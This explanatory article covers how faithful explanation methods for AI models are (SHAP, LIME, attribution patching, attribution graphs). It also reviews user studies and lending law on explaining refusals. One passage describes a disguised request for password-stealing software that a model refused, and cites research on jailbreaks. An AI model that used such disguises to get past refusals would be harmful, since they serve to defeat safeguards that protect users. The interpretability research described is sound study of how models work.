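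This stops a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from picking whichever LIME settings look best for each applicant. The lender could still train a biased model whose LIME explanations don't reveal the bias, and a correctly computed explanation can still be uninformative. But Yadav and colleagues mention that a developer could also prove a distance from an applicant's input within which the model's decision never changes. The applicant could rely on that proof however complicated the model was, because it covers every input within that distance.

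## Linear explanations of language models

Unlike a lender's model, which takes a fixed list of features such as income and debt, a language model takes text of any length, so anyone explaining its output has to choose what counts as a feature. Choosing the score to explain is easier. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable, so an attribution can be a feature's contribution to the logit of the token that the model produced.

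The simplest features are the words of the prompt. Researchers also use features inside the model. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and the individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

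Here *h* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is a fixed direction, and *aᵢ* is how active feature *i* is. Training favours sums that closely match *h* with nearly all the *aᵢ* at zero. Some of the resulting features have recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

One way to find out what a feature does is to remove it, by deleting a word or setting an *aᵢ* to zero. But the resulting sentence or internal state may be unlike any that occurred in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that none of the standard methods handles this well. Gradients don't require removing anything, but they can give a poor estimate of the effect of large changes. SHAP and similar methods do make large changes, but they replace features with stand-ins such as zero vectors or random tokens, so the result may only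 show how the model extrapolates.

The same doubt applies to tests of explanations. If removing the top-ranked word barely changes the output, the explanation may be wrong, or the altered prompt may be so strange that the result means little.

### Testing word attributions

A softer version of the test removes words at random instead of deleting a fixed set. It keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the vector to zero. If the attributions are good, the model's next-token probabilities should stay close to the original. A companion test instead uses the scaled attribution as the probability of removing each word, which should change the output a lot.

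Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests are flawed because a method that assigns higher scores keeps more words. A method that gives each of 100 words a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 of them, while one that gives each a score of 0.2 keeps about 20, although neither ranks any word above another. On movie reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on the keeping test, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and scored 0.086 to 0.089.

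They corrected for this by raising every attribution to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words. Squaring 0.9 and 0.5, for example, gives 0.81 and 0.25, which lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.53 without changing the order. They then compared eight methods against random attributions on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets.

Random attributions now came last on the keeping test for both models. But on the removal test, one model averaged 0.499 with random attributions and between 0.490 and 0.520 with the eight methods, so most of them had little or no advantage. Methods beat random attributions only at settings that keep (or, in the removal test, remove) more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

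They also acknowledge that zeroed word vectors may still differ from natural text, and one of their results supports this worry. The removal score divides the change in the output from zeroing some of the words by the change from zeroing all of them. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's scores were all above 1.5, so zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing every word. Such scores are hard to interpret as a measure of the words' influence.

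Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blanks altogether. They treat the word as unknown and average over everything that could stand in its place, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with this word unknown})}$$

Suppose a response has probability 0.8 with the actual word and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative, and the rest of the prompt makes the actual word 75% likely. The denominator is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, so the attribution is 0.25. If the actual word were 95% likely, the attribution would fall to 0.04, even though swapping the word would lower the response's probability just as much. Like SHAP with conditional filling, this method stays near plausible inputs but assigns little attribution to a word that the context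 makes predictable.

A language model reads its own earlier output as it writes, unlike the news classifier in the 2022 disagreement study, which made a single prediction per sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that most word attributions ignore this. Suppose a model writes an intermediate step and then an answer. The step depends 90% on word A of the prompt and 10% on word B, and the answer depends 10% on A, 20% on B and 70% on the step. B has twice as much direct influence on the answer as A, but when influence through the step is included, A gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and B gets 0.27.

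Tracing influence this way improved measured faithfulness by 40% on average. The arithmetic requires shares that are never negative and add up to 1, so Walker and Ewetz set negative attributions to zero. A word that only made the answer less likely would therefore disappear from the explanation.

### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on the features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to describe the activations at layer 7 while the model read movie-review sentences. GPT-2 doesn't classify reviews by itself, so they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the feature activations whether a sentence was positive. One was a linear model (76% accuracy), and the other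 was a small neural network that used only 116 of the features (74%).

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input explained the probes' scores, but the test used GPT-2's own output. The researchers changed a feature inside GPT-2 and measured how this affected the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". A poor match between SHAP's explanation and the measured effect could mean that SHAP misdescribed the probe, or that the probe relied on different features from GPT-2. The test can't distinguish these two causes, but it does address what drives the language model, which is what users of such explanations want to know.

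For the neural probe, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their attributions matched GPT-2's behavior less well. When the researchers increased each of the 116 features in turn, the size of a feature's average SHAP attribution had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of its effect. The correlation for the direction of the effect was −0.16, which was not statistically significant. Because all three methods were explaining the same probe, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right about the language model.

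The researchers also removed features one at a time in 100 sentences. For each sentence, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP attributions in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average attributions over 2,000 sentences. They set each feature to zero, rebuilt the activations and recorded the change in the two logits. They measured this change against a rebuilt version with no feature removed, so the autoencoder's own errors didn't count as effects. They then tested whether the sentence's own attributions or the averages predicted the effects better.

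An inactive feature complicates this comparison, because setting zero to zero does nothing. Many features with large averages are inactive in any given sentence, so the averages look bad for a reason unrelated to how well they rank the features that are present. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with active features only. The table gives the average rank correlation with the measured effects:

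| Probe | Aspect of the effect | All features: local | All features: average | Active only: local | Active only: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural | Size | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural | Direction | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The local attributions seemed much better than the averages at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared once inactive features were excluded, and for the neural probe it reversed. Their advantage in direction remained, and they beat the averages in about nine out of ten sentences.

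That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the local correlations for direction are only 0.09 to 0.14 and most of the gap comes from how badly the averages did. There is a mathematical reason for the averages to fail. For the linear probe, as for the lender's linear model, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. Averaged over many sentences, the attribution becomes the weight times the difference between the feature's average activation in those sentences and in the background. Both groups were random draws from the same reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are sampling noise. Exact Shapley values cancel like this for any model, because swapping the explained input with a background example reverses the sign of every attribution. The linear probe's raw weights, which don't cancel, had a correlation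 of 0.41 with the direction of the effects when the researchers increased the features.

The choice of baseline probably weakened the local results too. SHAP compares a feature with its average activation, while the test compares it with zero. So a feature with a positive weight that is active but below its average gets a negative attribution, much as the applicant's below-average income did. Yet removing the feature would lower the probe's score.

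Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, about the same as guessing, although GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect. They studied one small model, one layer and one task, so it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models.

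### Attribution patching

Researchers who want to know which parts of a language model produce a behaviour often use activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, for example with a name swapped, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. This measures the effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient calculation. If *M* is the output score, *a* the component's activation and δ the change that patching would make, then

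$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta)-M(a)}_{\text{true effect}}=\underbrace{\nabla M\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta}_{\text{curvature}}+\text{smaller terms}$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The estimate holds the slope fixed at its value for the original activation. For example, if *M* = *a*² and patching raises *a* from 1 to 2, the estimate is 2 and the true effect is 3. The missing 1 is the curvature term, the same kind of error that made the loan applicant's predicted score unreliable.

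Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimate with the true effect for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. They also tried adding the curvature term, either in one step or in five smaller ones:

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
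|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2 | Choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M | Recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works very well for some tasks but barely helps with factual recall, where the errors were largest. For Pythia-410M's name task, a single correction step made the error much worse because the change in activation was too large for a second-order approximation.

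The curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the component itself, so failures are hard to spot by looking at a component alone. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang therefore propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. The score is 0.5 in the *a*² example. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

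Errors in the estimates matter less if the ranking is right, and it often is. On GPT-2's name task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. But it underestimated the importance of one head, known for detecting repeated tokens, by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it.

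Attention is a known weak point for linear explanations. An attention weight is the share of a head's attention that goes to a particular token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only once the token's attention score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, that is a rise of 4.6, which takes the weight to 0.50, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives only 0.06.

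The estimate can fail even as a rough guide. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects of patching in models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. For one of these models, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to the directions in the instructions, but the true effect was negative.

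### Graphs that are linear by construction

Attribution patching approximates a curved model with a straight line. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead built a substitute for the model in which the steps between features really are linear, at least for one prompt. They did it as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, using a sparse set of features.
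2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, meaning how much each token attends to every other.
3. Freeze the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their scale under control.
4. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP blocks, add the difference back as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.

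The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. This is gradient × input again, but without the approximation error. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. Suppose a feature for basketball receives 1.2 from a "Michael Jordan" feature, 0.5 from a "sport" feature and 0.8 from an error node. The total of 2.5 is exact, but about a third of it comes from the error node and is unexplained.

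With the error nodes in place, the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error nodes are constants that would make up for any transcoder, however bad. The construction guarantees the match, just as SHAP's construction guarantees completeness. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

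The usefulness of these explanations therefore depends on how much the error nodes contribute. Without error nodes and without the freezing, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts, on which the model was more than 80% confident. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt and 39% from error nodes. The graph scored 80% on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for explaining a node's immediate inputs.

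Others have reported similar or better figures for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reached about 0.8 on the strict measure and 0.95 on the lenient one for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But an explanation can score high and still depend heavily on the error nodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) removed these nodes for ten prompts and found that the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the original model's rose from 0.0014 to 47. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. The increase proves that the error nodes are necessary, as the paper concludes, but it also shows how poorly the features reproduce the model's output without them.

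People also simplify the graphs before reading them. Anthropic's default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which sparse-feature circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

### What happened when researchers intervened

One can test an attribution graph's predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, far higher than any in the SHAP experiment on GPT-2, although the figures aren't directly comparable. This test ignored the direction of the effects. It also kept the attention patterns frozen in the original model, so it couldn't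 reveal mistakes caused by freezing them. The researchers also point out that the frozen setup nearly guarantees that one feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of whether the graph predicts indirect effects.

One layer after a change, the substitute's response pointed in roughly the same direction as the model's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The error in the response's size grew faster than the error in its direction, possibly because of the frozen denominators.

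Individual cases can still be convincing. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that worked out the last digit and another that estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the size estimate and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Reversing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, which suggests that the features they had found carried only part of the mechanism.

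Freezing attention weakens an explanation most when the main thing to explain is why the model attended to a particular token. When a text about visiting Aunt Sally ends in "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits why the model attended to it, which is that the word before it was also "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole internal state, so how much is lost depends on the behaviour and the intervention.

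Error nodes caused a different failure. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for safety work, because unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

### Training a model to be explained

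Madsen and colleagues conclude that the model should learn to support its explanations during training. They ask for two things. The attributions should predict what an intervention does, and the intervention should be of a kind that the model met in training. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked tokens, so replacing a word with a mask gives it a familiar kind of input. Just before its output, it also passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts, which makes each logit an exact sum:

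$$\text{logit}=\sum_c \phi_c+\rho$$

Here φ*c* is the contribution of concept *c*, and ρ is whatever the concepts don't cover. Anthropic's graphs also have an unexplained remainder, but this sum describes the model that produces the text rather than a substitute that might work differently.

The developers report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the exact sum covers only the last step, and the network that computes each concept's activity is as hard to interpret as any other. The labels can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its attribution would correctly predict the effect of switching it off, but a reader who trusted the label would not realise that they had also switched off information about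 gender.

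## What users and loan applicants conclude from the explanations

Finding out how an explanation affects the people who read it takes experiments in which researchers give different people different explanations, or none, and compare how they do. Measuring how well the explanation fits the model isn't enough, because people can misread a correct explanation, or avoid harm from a false one by ignoring it.

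### Explanations of known accuracy

With a real model, it is hard to know exactly how wrong an explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by using an invented AI. They drew random-looking curves and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to each one. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell which one determined the class. A heatmap, made to look like a typical attribution chart, highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. Some participants saw heatmaps that covered exactly the right stretch, while others saw heatmaps shifted sideways to overlap it by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

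The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. They would have been right about half the time by guessing.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

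Bad explanations clearly made people's answers less accurate. At 70% and 55% overlap, most people did little better than guessing, and nobody got more than three-quarters of the answers right. The effect of a slightly wrong explanation is less clear. Reducing overlap from 100% to 85% could have changed accuracy by anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2.

Correct explanations often failed too. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe what distinguished the two classes. The heatmaps marked the relevant areas but didn't show what to look for in them. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't help identify bad ones, because the ratings were related to performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Baer and colleagues used artificial heatmaps, so their percentages don't carry over to LIME or SHAP,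 but the experiment shows that a faithful explanation is not enough to ensure understanding.

### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model unusually likely to predict a high income at that age. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a sum of one-feature curves that people can inspect directly.

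On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four people noticed the problem with age. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some SHAP users trusted the tool because it was popular, like the practitioners who chose between conflicting explanations by reputation.

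Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the normal charts. The others saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model, but did not significantly change their confidence in the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds considered it ready.

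Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis of a local explanation showed, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users, but SHAP users read the charts less accurately and found the task more demanding.

Every participant had some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without one. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several studies of lay users and of practitioners have found similar misuse and excessive trust.

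### Whether decisions improve

The most encouraging early evidence came from an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists used recorded operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that showed predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. However, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody in the experiment saw the predictions without the explanations. The predictions alone could therefore account for the whole improvement.

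In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases using the transaction data alone, the data with a model's risk score, or the data with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. The analysts were more accurate when an explanation accompanied the data and score, but they were most accurate with the data alone.

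Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new purchases, and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. They had made several changes to bring the task closer to the analysts' real work:

- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as it did in practice, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could refer a difficult case to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or reject it.
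- Some analysts' cases came with random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any explanation at all would have the same effect.
- Mistakes counted according to what they would cost the shop.

The last change can reverse a result, because an analyst who misses one $2,000 fraud makes fewer mistakes than one who wrongly blocks two $20 purchases, but costs the shop far more. So much changed at once that it is hard to know which change removed the earlier benefit. There were 500 purchases per condition, but three analysts are too few to represent the profession.

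*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases included real financial transactions and public data on credit, income and maternal health. Each participant reviewed some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed in what they substituted for absent features.

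The table gives odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, the baseline is having no explanation, so a value of 1 means no difference and 1.5 means 50% higher odds. The baseline for clarity is the average explanation.

| What replaces absent features | Correct decisions | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
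| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from a background example | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar examples (conditional filling) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from inputs altered to change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from examples with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

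No version significantly changed the accuracy of decisions, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's advice. The worry is reasonable, but higher confidence doesn't prove that people followed bad advice more often. There may also have been a moderate benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the version with the best accuracy result runs from about 0.8 to 1.7.

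The same study tested whether common technical measures of explanation quality predict what people think of the explanations. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

Clinicians' reactions are mixed. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's output made no significant difference to healthcare professionals' satisfaction, trust or reported understanding. The cardiovascular specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly liked SHAP for a quick overview, though this doesn't show that they understood it. One of them sensibly suggested using SHAP for the patient's current state and counterfactual explanations for "what-if" questions.

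Some newer systems use a language model to turn SHAP values into prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this prose on two other language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had to estimate how far off an energy forecast was. Given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, they chose the right size of error 41.7% of the time. When the prose was added, they were right 39.2% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Always answering "medium" would have been right 48% of the time. In another test, the prose made the two models worse at recognising forecasts that they shouldn't trust. These results don't show how people would do, but they are a reason to run the experiment on people.

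### Mistaking the model for the world

A person can also understand what an explanation shows about a model but wrongly treat it as a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42%, the researchers clearly drew conclusions about the data, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. Another 15% used ambiguous language.

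Such conclusions are safe only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the model describes the world correctly. Ragodos and colleagues tested this with simulated loan applications, using an approval rule they had written. Under that rule, a high credit score helped most, missed payments hurt, and being married helped slightly. They trained a neural network on the results, and it predicted 86% of new cases correctly.

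One simulated applicant, John, was married, had missed no payments and got his loan. SHAP gave missed payments the largest positive attribution and marriage the largest negative one. Someone looking for facts about lending might conclude that missing payments helps and being married hurts, when the opposite is true in both cases.

These mistakes have different causes. The attribution for missed payments makes sense, because John had missed fewer than average, which helped him. The mistake is to read it as the effect of missing more payments. But the attribution for marriage should have been positive, because John was married and the true rule favoured married people. The network had probably learned a different rule, perhaps because married applicants were also more likely to have a cosigner.

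The researchers then simulated 100 datasets with 3 to 100 features. The conditions were almost ideal, because the features were unrelated and a linear rule determined every outcome. Even so, with more than 20 features, SHAP attributions generally had the same sign as the true effect less than half the time, and LIME attributions only about half the time.

SHAP's result is less damning than it looks because, as with the lender's linear model, a below-average value reverses the sign of the attribution. About half of the values in these datasets were below average, so SHAP would show the "wrong" sign about half the time even for a model that had learned the rule perfectly. LIME's result is more worrying because its weights are supposed to resemble slopes, and the researchers had switched off the division into ranges that often distorts them. The researchers suggest that with many features, a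 model can predict well in more ways without learning the true rule.

In the loan simulation, dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about 0 to about 0.6. A more accurate network also helped, but some signs were still wrong even when the network separated approved from refused applicants almost perfectly. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, then testing them in other ways.

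### What the law requires after a refusal

A refused applicant mainly needs to know about the lender's decision, not about borrowers in general. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

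The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence", for example, without adding that it was too short.

For credit scores, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also compare the applicant with people who only just passed. These methods can give different answers:

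| | Points for income | Points for debt | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 | |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 40 | Income (15 points) |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 42 | Debt (12 points) |

This is again a choice of background data. When a score is a simple sum of points, the shortfalls are the SHAP attributions with the sign reversed, and the background is either all applicants or those who just passed. So American rules already allow two lenders with identical scoring systems to give the same person different main reasons. But they don't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, which could be a problem if the lender's SHAP software produces a different top three on each run, as it did for Alice.

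The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, with less emphasis on a list of factors. In case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

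A lender can get that last piece of information by querying the model directly, but not from a SHAP value.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers several kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right starts on August 2, 2026. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't prescribe an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME.

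### When the lender chooses the explanation

A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation, but a lender that has refused someone a loan may prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes methods such as LIME and SHAP unsuitable for holding lenders to account. The lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the background data and the model itself. Each choice may be defensible, but together they let the lender pick from many explanations, and the applicant sees only the one it picks.

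The researchers give several examples of how much these choices matter:

- On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each.
- In a simple dataset with two groups of people, changing the background from one group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.
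- On the German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, all of them describing changes that would reverse the decision.

None of this requires dishonesty, although model owners can also deliberately produce harmless-looking explanations of harmful models.

Bordt and colleagues argue that having an outside examiner check the explanations would make them redundant. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner has to be able to query the model. Someone who can do that may as well ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women. Access to the code and training data would allow more tests, but the researchers think it still wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because a complicated model generally has no single correct explanation.

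This is a strong argument against using attributions to detect discrimination, but a weaker one against giving reasons at all. An examiner's tests show how the model treats people in general, but they don't show which facts affected one applicant. If a notice lists missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, they can ask the lender to correct the record. The notice can be useful in this way even if its reasons aren't uniquely correct.

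Some statements about a model are easier to check than others, even when there is no single true explanation. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a lender tells Mr. Smith that an extra €10,000 of income would have got him the loan. Anyone who can query the model can check this with one query. The lender can still choose which of the 100 or more true statements to give Mr. Smith, and might choose the least helpful, but it would risk discovery if it gave him a false one.

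A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom further by requiring it to fix the method, settings and background data before it receives any applications. Cryptographic proofs like those in ExpProof could then show that the lender had kept to these choices. Bordt and colleagues accept that good default settings exist in some cases, but point out that the lender could still choose the model. The requirement would therefore keep a lender from picking a convenient explanation for each applicant, but not from picking a convenient model at the start.

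They conclude that if society isn't willing to give lenders that much discretion, it should forbid such models and require simpler ones that people can interpret directly. They expect simpler models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this where the two sides' interests conflict. A refused applicant with a copy of a simple scorecard could at least calculate the effect of a higher income or a lower debt without relying on the lender's choice of explanation.
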